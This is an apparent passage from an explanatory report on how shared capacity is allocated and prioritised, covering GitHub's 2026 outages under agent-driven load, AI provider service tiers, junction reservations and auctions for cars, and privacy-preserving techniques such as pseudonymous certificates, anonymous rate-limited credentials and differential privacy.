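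The operator could also make each customer's share proportional to what they pay. Ten accounts at $20 a month would then get the same total share as one account at $200, so customers would gain nothing by splitting their spending across accounts. The operator would have to abolish free accounts or give them all a single joint share. As with auctions, customers with more money would still get more of the server.

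A scheduler could also divide capacity in two stages, first among customers and then among each customer's agents, as Lee and colleagues do within a job. That would stop one customer's agents from crowding out other customers, but it would still require deciding who counts as a customer.

### GitHub's growth in 2026

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where software developers store and share code, began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale. In *An update on GitHub availability*, GitHub (2026) attributes the higher target mainly to agents, whose use in software development had accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025.

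The growth is easy to overstate because GitHub's published counts of commits, or saved changes to code, are inconsistent. The April update showed a monthly peak of 1.4 billion, and a statement in August put the figure at 2.9 billion. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports 7.38 billion for September, more than five times the figure for September 2025. That implies at most about 1.5 billion in September 2025, close to the peak in April's chart, but GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported a record of nearly 100 million for August 2025. These figures must come from different counting methods, so the comparison between the two Septembers is the most useful. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* gives the increase over the year as sixfold.

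Agents account for much of this. Developers propose changes through pull requests, and agents wrote the first draft of 110 million of them in September, according to EconoTimes. Their share rose from 17% in March to more than 40%. The number of other pull requests seems to have grown too. The percentages imply about 90 million in March and, if the agents' share was still under half, between 110 and 165 million in September.

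The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software newsletter, was sceptical of the explanation GitHub gave in the spring. It obtained GitHub's data and found that load had grown about 3.5 times over two years, which it did not consider extreme. That objection is weaker after the summer, when load grew much faster.

### Load failures and software faults

Extra capacity would have prevented only some of GitHub's outages. The table covers the two incidents in the April update and the five that GitHub (2026) lists in its availability report for August. GitHub Actions runs automated tests and other jobs, and Copilot is GitHub's AI coding assistant.

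| Date and duration | What failed | What set it off | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Merging of some grouped pull requests | A faulty change to the software | Software |
| 27 April | Search | Overload, probably from an attack by hijacked computers | Load |
| 6 August, 10 h 42 min | GitHub Actions | A routine update briefly reduced capacity in a service near its limit | Load, prolonged by a bug |
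| 17 August, 7 h 35 min | Logins and services across the site | A new peak in traffic | Load, amplified by a bug |
| 20 August, 9 h 54 min | Status reports on Copilot agents' tasks | An outage at a database provider | Outside supplier |
| 26 August, 2 h 50 min | GitHub Actions | A burst of events hit a database near its limit | Load |
| 27 August, 2 h 8 min | One AI model in Copilot | A fault at the model's provider | Outside supplier |

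The April software fault silently undid earlier changes in 658 code repositories. More servers wouldn't have helped, and neither would a fairer queue.

The outage on 17 August was the most widespread. Traffic overwhelmed one data centre's load balancers, the machines that spread requests across servers, and a component did not expand as it should have. Logins then began to fail across many services. Clients retried failed requests, which made the overload worse. If half of attempts fail and every client retries until it succeeds, the servers receive twice the original number of requests. Pulsetic's *GitHub Status · History · Incident #6470* (2026), a copy of GitHub's status page, traces some of the retries to the code editor VS Code and adds that automated scraping of GitHub's content slowed the recovery.

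In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, GitHub's chief technology officer, Fedorov (2026), blamed insufficient capacity and wrote that no code or configuration change had caused either of the two outages he discussed. *GitHub Outage* (2026), a blog post, quotes this statement and a reply from Alejandro Forero Cuervo, an engineer who had worked on overload protection at Google. Cuervo argued that every system has limited capacity, so the real fault was that GitHub's system collapsed under excess demand instead of slowing down gracefully.

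The traffic peak set off the outage, but the retry bug and the component that failed to expand made it much larger. GitHub's repair list for 17 August contains mostly limits and fixes, including tighter rules on retries. After 26 August, GitHub also found that nothing had automatically slowed incoming work when the database came under strain, so engineers had to set the limits by hand during the outage.

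### Whose work waits

Cuervo proposed rejecting the lowest-priority traffic first. A reader who runs a company's software operations replied that GitHub had no obvious way to decide which customers' work mattered least. Another reader answered that the work of people who don't pay mattered least.

During the outages on 6 and 26 August, GitHub slowed jobs that events on the platform trigger automatically, such as the tests that run when somebody uploads code. This partly protects interactive use, but it doesn't separate people from agents, because uploads from either trigger tests.

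The clearest division in GitHub's systems is between users who have logged in and those who haven't. In its availability report for June, GitHub (2026) describes moving all anonymous reading of pull requests to a separate service, which keeps that traffic off the main application. Anonymous users also face lower rate limits, which GitHub tightened in 2025. But an agent using its owner's account counts as logged in, just as its owner does, and GitHub doesn't appear to have published any rule that puts people ahead of agents.

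GitHub has limited its AI assistant more directly. GitHub's *Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+* (2026) describes a limit for overall reliability and a limit for each particular model. Users who reach the first have to wait until their session resets, while users who reach the second can switch to another model. GitHub advised users to spread their requests over time and offered higher limits on more expensive plans. GitHub (2026) announced at the end of August that it would reopen sign-ups for the business and enterprise versions of Copilot, with changes to billing. Closing sign-ups protects existing customers at the expense of new ones.

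For years, GitHub slowed uploads on each of its file servers so that one customer couldn't monopolise the machine. It later came to treat this as an artificial limit (GitHub, 2021, *Improving large monorepo performance on GitHub*). A cap on the whole server slows everyone on it, including customers who send very little. A separate counter for each customer, as Sheng and colleagues use, would slow only the heavy ones.

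### Paying to go first, or to wait

AI providers mostly let price decide. Lee and colleagues' survey in late 2026 found six types of service, with these examples:

| Tier | What the customer gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Processors that no other customer uses | Together AI, Nebius |
| Reserved | A guaranteed amount of throughput | Azure, Google |
| Priority | Preference on shared servers, with shorter delays | Azure, Google, AWS |
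| Standard | Shared servers, with speed that varies with load | Google, AWS |
| Flex | A discount for accepting longer delays or throttling | Google, AWS |
| Batch | A discount for bulk work delivered later | Together AI, Alibaba |

Copilot's more expensive plans raise the cap on how much a customer can use. A priority tier instead puts a customer's requests ahead of others when the servers are busy, so its benefit depends on how many others have bought it.

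Suppose a provider gives priority customers a weight of 2 and standard customers a weight of 1, and everybody always has requests waiting. If a share $q$ of customers buys priority, their service as a multiple of an equal share is

$$\text{priority} = \frac{2}{1+q}, \qquad \text{standard} = \frac{1}{1+q}$$

The first customers to buy priority get almost twice an equal share. When half the customers have bought it, they get 1.33 times an equal share and the rest get 0.67. When all but one have bought it, the buyers are back to about an equal share, and the last standard customer gets half of one. Customers who upgraded to escape the queue then pay more for the same service. Reserved and dedicated capacity doesn't lose its value this way, but it may sit idle when its owner has no work.

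Discounted tiers give users a reason to be truthful about urgency, which free priority claims don't. A driver who can claim priority for free has no reason to admit that a trip isn't urgent, but the owner of an overnight code-checking agent saves money by admitting that its work can wait. The provider doesn't need to know whether a request comes from a person or an agent, and splitting the work among ten accounts brings no advantage if the discount applies to every token. But the standard and priority tiers don't protect people from being outbid. A company that can afford priority for all its agents goes ahead of a student who is waiting at the screen for one answer at the standard price.

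## What a request for priority reveals about its sender

A customer who sends only some jobs to a model server's discounted tier shows the provider which jobs can't wait. Every priority rule requires some information about the people it serves, and rules that respond more closely to need usually require more.

| Rule | What the coordinator has to know | What it can work out from many requests |
|---|---|---|
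| First come, first served | Order of arrival | When somebody uses the resource |
| Reservation at a junction | Lane, arrival time, speed, turn, size of the car | Routes and daily schedule |
| Bus priority | Position, lateness, passenger load | Little about any one passenger |
| Auction | What going first is worth to the passenger | Income, and which trips matter most |
| Karma | The bid, and the balance of a lasting account | How often somebody is in a hurry, and when |
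| Usage limit | Each customer's recent use | Working hours and volume of work |

Dresner and Stone mention drivers' privacy as one reason to keep messages short, yet their reservation request includes the vehicle's permanent identification number. The coordinator needs a label to match a cancellation with a booking, but only until the car has crossed, so a new random number at each junction would be enough.

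### Following a car without a name

Changing the number a car sends with its requests doesn't hide its route. If 600 cars an hour use a road and one in fifty can send requests, such a car passes about every five minutes. Suppose one sends a request at a junction, and the next junction receives a request within 10 seconds of the time expected for that car. The chance that another car able to send requests passed in that window is about 6%, so an observer can be fairly sure that both requests came from the same car. If every car sent requests, the observer would be less sure, because about three other cars would also pass in that window.

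Tan and Yang (2023) argue in *Privacy-Preserving Adaptive Traffic Signal Control in a Connected Vehicle Environment* that simple traffic models can reconstruct routes from anonymous reports, especially while few cars are connected. An observer can then use a route to identify the driver. If a car's first request each weekday comes from the same residential street and its last morning request from beside the same hospital, the observer knows roughly where the driver lives and works.

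### Scooter data in Los Angeles

In 2018, the Los Angeles Department of Transportation began requiring permits from companies that rent out electric scooters, as Gonzalez (2023) describes in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Dep't of Transp*. To get a permit, a company had to send the city the real-time location of every scooter.

The riders who sued alleged that the data included each scooter's route, to within a few dozen feet, but nothing that directly linked a trip to its rider (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2021). The city wanted the data so that it could manage the companies and the public right of way.

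The riders, Justin Sanchez and Eric Alejo, used scooters to travel from home to work, to friends and to businesses. The ACLU of Northern California's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* gives the example of a trip that starts at a home and ends at a therapist's office. *Clinic Files Technologists' Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case* (Albert, 2021) reports that seven experts in privacy and urban planning also told the appeal court that the data was not anonymous.

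The district court dismissed the riders' case, and the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, agreed in May 2022 in an opinion by Judge Hurwitz (2022), *Sanchez v. LADOT*. The city's main obstacle was *Carpenter*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for a suspect's phone location records. The Ninth Circuit found that scooters differ from phones in two ways. People who rent a scooter knowingly give the company its location, whereas a phone reports its position without any such choice. A phone also stays with one person all day, while a scooter carries many people on separate short trips. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that the ruling leaves open whether police would need a warrant for one customer's past trips.

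Both differences would be smaller for a private car that requests a path through junctions. The same person usually drives it every day, and a driver who can't cross without a reservation has little choice about requesting one. A court might therefore protect drivers better than scooter riders, but drivers can't rely on that.

Los Angeles could probably have met part of its aim with less data. To deal with scooters that block pavements, a city needs to know where they are parked, not the routes they took. But a city that receives only totals has to trust the companies' figures.

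### Certificates that keep changing

A junction must be able to reject messages from impostors, so it can't simply accept unsigned ones. Standards for connected cars therefore provide for pseudonyms, temporary certificates that prove a sender is authorised without naming it:

1. An authority checks that the car is genuine and issues it a batch of short-lived certificates.
2. The car signs its messages with one of them, and the junction checks the authority's signature on the certificate.
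3. After a few minutes, the car switches to another certificate and changes its radio address at the same moment.
4. If the car sends false messages, the authority can trace its certificates and cancel the rest.

The scheme hides the car's name from junctions but not from the authority, and a listener may still be able to link the pseudonyms. A car that drives at 14 metres per second and reports its position ten times a second moves 1.4 metres between messages. If it changes pseudonyms, the listener sees one certificate stop and another start 1.4 metres further on, in the same lane and at the same speed. Changing pseudonyms hides a car better when many cars do it together, or when the car stays silent for a while, but a silent car can't book a path. Dresner and Stone's request also describes the car in detail, so an unusual vehicle would stand out under any pseudonym.

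*Private-MP* (Tan, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2025) replaces pseudonyms with group signatures. Each signature proves that some authorised car sent the message, but a recipient can't tell whether two messages came from the same car. The cars also encrypt their data so that a roadside computer can add up the reports without reading them. Only the control centre can decrypt the total.

Finally, each car decides at random whether to report at all. Suppose half the cars must report for the signal to work well, and a car that reported at the last junction reports at the next with probability 0.3. To keep the share at half, a car that stayed silent must report with probability 0.7. Only about one car in 250 would then report at five junctions in a row.

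Tan and colleagues tested the system in a two-hour simulation of five junctions. Adding privacy protection to the controller increased average delay because fewer cars reported. The private version still beat a controller that used only road detectors, whatever the share of connected cars. When half the cars were connected, it also narrowed the gap in delay between connected and unconnected cars, because the signal relied less on reports from connected cars.

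This protection suits signals that the coordinator needs only as totals, but a car that wants a particular slot has to tell the coordinator which car is asking.

### Bids that others can't read

In most auctions, losers keep their money, but bidders who offer information have revealed it even if they lose. In *Privacy-Preserving Intersection Management for Autonomous Vehicles*, Kökciyan, Erdogan and colleagues propose that cars bid with facts such as the purpose of the trip or the driver's age. A trusted coordinator converts the facts into points. Each driver decides which facts are too private to share, and cars reveal the others one at a time, stopping when they can't beat the current highest bid.

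One simulation of 4,563 meetings between two cars, based on real British accidents, gave each fact a car might reveal a random privacy value. When drivers were willing to share anything with a value up to 0.8 out of 1, revealing facts one by one exposed 58% of the total privacy value, compared with 69% when cars revealed all shareable facts at once. When drivers' limit was 0.3, the figures were 7% and 12%.

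The example weights have a serious flaw. Each fact earns 0.2 to 0.25 points, so a car that reveals four facts always outscores one that reveals three, whatever the facts are. An ambulance whose driver withheld only their age would lose to a shopper who revealed all four facts.

When two cars meet in a second-price auction, the winner pays the other driver's bid, and so learns exactly what going first was worth to that driver. Encryption can't prevent this, but it can hide the bids from the coordinator.

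Airports have a similar problem in bad weather, when they must delay arrivals and airlines don't want rivals or the operator to know which flights matter most to them. Gruber, Harzfeld and colleagues, in *A Privacy-Preserving Target Time Management System for Air Traffic Flow Management*, tested a system that works as follows:

1. Each airline scores every available arrival time for each of its flights and encrypts the scores.
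2. Three computers receive the encrypted scores, in a form that none of them can read alone.
3. An optimiser that can't see the scores proposes several hundred possible flight lists.
4. The three computers jointly work out how well each list suits the airlines. They report only limited information, such as the ranking of the lists.
5. The optimiser combines the better lists into new ones and repeats the process, up to 100,000 evaluations in all.

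The laboratory tests used data from 51 real periods of restricted arrivals at Zurich Airport. Gruber and colleagues conclude that the results were almost as good as the best possible, but their scale makes the gap look smaller than it is. The scale runs from the worst possible list to the best, and the worst lists contain impossible arrivals with penalties of hundreds of billions of points. In their example with 122 flights, one list earned 6.1 million of a possible 7.0 million points from the airlines' scores. That is 13% below the maximum, but it rates 0.9999957 on their scale. The airport's own score was 14% below its maximum, though perhaps no list could reach both maximums.

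Assuming no network delay between the three computers, the median run took 7 to 20 minutes, depending on the number of flights and how much information the computers revealed. A car two seconds from a crossing can't wait that long, but airlines often can, and the optimiser can stop early with a worse list.

Hiding a bid only until the auction closes is much faster. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) describes a protocol that conceals a bid's value, its existence and the bidder's identity. Generating the auction proof takes 13 milliseconds and checking it takes under a millisecond. Proving that a bidder is eligible takes up to another 159 milliseconds. That would be quick enough for many junctions, but the bidders reveal their bids afterwards.

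Zurich has used prioritisation in an eight-week live trial, but the airlines trusted an operator with their scores. The encrypted version is still a laboratory system. A proposed rule to keep outcomes fair over time adjusts each airline's scores according to its results in the last 20 restricted periods. Gruber and colleagues have not yet combined this rule with encryption.

### Quotas for agents without names

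Websites usually limit heavy users by internet address or account. Many agents run on the same few platforms, so a site that blocks an address to stop one abusive agent may block thousands of others. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes a way to limit each user without identifying anyone. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, describes two designs. The simpler one, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), works like this:

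1. A user logs in to an AI platform, which vouches that the user hasn't already collected a credential for this period.
2. The user's software creates a secret and sends it to an issuer in disguised form. The issuer certifies it, for up to 1,000 requests for example, without seeing it.
3. For each request, the software derives a fresh token from the credential, with a proof that the token is valid. The proof doesn't reveal the credential.
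4. The website checks the proof and refuses any token it has seen before. It can't tell whether two different tokens came from the same user.

In Cloudflare's tests, the issuer took 1.35 milliseconds to create an ARC credential for 1,000 requests, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens of an older type. But each ARC token takes 0.74 milliseconds to check, compared with 0.057 for a single-use token. Over all 1,000 requests, servers would therefore need about 740 milliseconds for ARC and 156 for the older tokens. Either total is negligible if a language model takes seconds to answer each request.

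A website can't cancel an ARC credential, so an abusive agent can use up its whole quota. The other design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, solves this by replacing the credential after every request. The site deducts credits according to the resources the request used, without seeing the balance, and can refuse to issue a replacement. The agent has to wait for each replacement before its next request, so twenty sub-agents can't share one credential at the same time. Both designs require the issuer and the website to share a secret key, which limits a Cloudflare credential to sites that use Cloudflare.

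These systems are still at an early stage. Cloudflare built a demonstration that issues credits and spends them to view a pizza menu. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, adopted ARC in October 2025 but won't finish the standard until cryptographers have reviewed it, according to the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025).

The user is anonymous only to the website and the issuer. If an agent runs on the platform's own servers, the platform can see which user it works for and which sites it visits.

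### Hiding one participant among many

Even if a coordinator keeps requests secret, its decisions can reveal them. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (Yang, Mushsharat and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could learn about other users of a system with a shared budget by sending ordinary requests and observing how the system treats them. A customer whose request suddenly takes longer can guess that somebody else is busy.

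Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding randomness, so that changing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any published result. An allocation can't meet this standard and still be useful. If a hospital has enough of two treatments for everybody and gives each patient the right one, a published list of who got which treatment reveals who has which illness.

Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Private Matchings and Allocations*, therefore use a weaker condition, joint differential privacy. Each person learns only their own result, and everybody else's results together must reveal little about that person. For data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in person $i$'s data, a method $M$ must satisfy

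$$\Pr[M(D)_{-i}\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')_{-i}\in S]+\delta$$

Here $M(D)_{-i}$ is what everyone except $i$ receives, and $S$ is any set of possible outcomes. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ allows a small probability of failure.

Their method simulates an auction with published prices. It counts the bids for each type of good, adds noise to the counts and raises the prices accordingly. Each person can work out from the prices which good to take, and nobody pays. If $\alpha$ is the average loss per person, on a scale where a good is worth at most 1, the number of copies of each good must be at least roughly

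$$s \ge \frac{1}{\alpha^3\varepsilon}$$

times a factor that grows slowly with the size of the problem. Halving the loss therefore takes about eight times as many copies.

Noise matters less when supply is large. A server that can handle 1,000 requests a minute can keep ten places free in case the coordinator miscounts demand by two or three, and lose only 1% of its capacity. Hsu and colleagues also prove that no method can keep the loss small when there are only a few copies of each good. Their proof adds "spies" who all slightly prefer the same good. If a spy misses out, somebody else has probably taken a copy, which reveals what that person wanted.

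A crossing has one good, the right to go first, and one spy, the other driver. In the karma example, each of the two drivers has an urgency of 1 on most days and 10 on the others. When both have ordinary trips, a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of going first. If driver B's trip becomes urgent and $\delta$ is zero, driver A's chance can fall by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, or A would learn too much from having to wait. The less urgent driver must therefore still go first with probability at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\varepsilon}$.

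| Privacy setting | Less urgent driver goes first | Average harm per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss (ε = 0) | 50% | 2.80 |
| ε = 0.1 | 45% | 2.66 |
| ε = 1 | 18% | 1.89 |
| ε = 3 | 2.5% | 1.43 |
| No privacy | 0% | 1.36 |

With strong privacy, the crossing decides who goes first hardly better than a coin toss would. At ε = 3 it works well, but a driver who goes first can be almost sure that the other wasn't in a hurry. The leaks also add up, so ten meetings at ε = 1 can reveal as much as one at ε = 10.

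Yang and colleagues prove a similar limit for requests that arrive one at a time. In the worst case, no method with joint differential privacy can guarantee more than $1-(1-\delta)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ of the best possible total. When δ is negligible, this limit is 73% at ε = 1 and 52% at ε = 0.1. Over many rounds, though, their methods come close to the best guarantees available without privacy. The operator of a busy model server could therefore hide individual customers with a modest loss in the total, but the operator of a quiet crossing couldn't hide one driver from another.

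### Duplicate accounts and anonymity

The more a system hides its participants' identities, the harder it is to tell whether two of them are the same person. IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, a set of slides, notes that a server can't tell whether several basic anonymous tokens belong to one client or to different clients. An operator with ten accounts would look the same as ten unrelated operators. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft standard for agents, accepts that anonymity also rules out block lists and audits of an agent's behaviour.

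The case for identifying people is strongest where each account receives a share of something, such as the common pot in a karma scheme. Identification also makes it possible to punish false claims. Anonymous systems can leave the identity check to someone else, as ARC does with AI platforms, but a person with accounts on five platforms could collect five quotas. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), which summarises a Cloudflare post, a rate limit can have only two of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable.

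The case for anonymity is that a record collected to prevent cheating can serve other purposes later. The Los Angeles ruling shows that American law may do little to stop a city from collecting such a record. Identification can also shut out honest users. Cloudflare reports that people who use a virtual private network, which hides their internet address, are more likely to be blocked. A scheme that demanded official documents would exclude people without them.

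As a compromise, an authority could check identity once, to confirm that somebody is a new participant, and then give them a single anonymous credential. The credential would hold their karma balance much as Anonymous Credit Tokens hold credits. Participants could spend and receive credits at junctions without revealing who they were. This scheme gives up decentralisation, because everybody has to trust the authority not to issue extra credentials. It also needs a way to replace a lost credential without giving the owner two.

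Junctions have one advantage over online services: a car can be in only one place, so a driver with ten accounts still needs only one path. But a car's radio could imitate ten cars, and if the car holds several valid certificates at once, it could sign each imaginary car's messages with a different one. Making the certificates valid one at a time would prevent this, but cars could then no longer choose a good moment to switch certificates. Emergency vehicles are an easier case, because an ambulance crew on a call has little reason to hide what they are driving.
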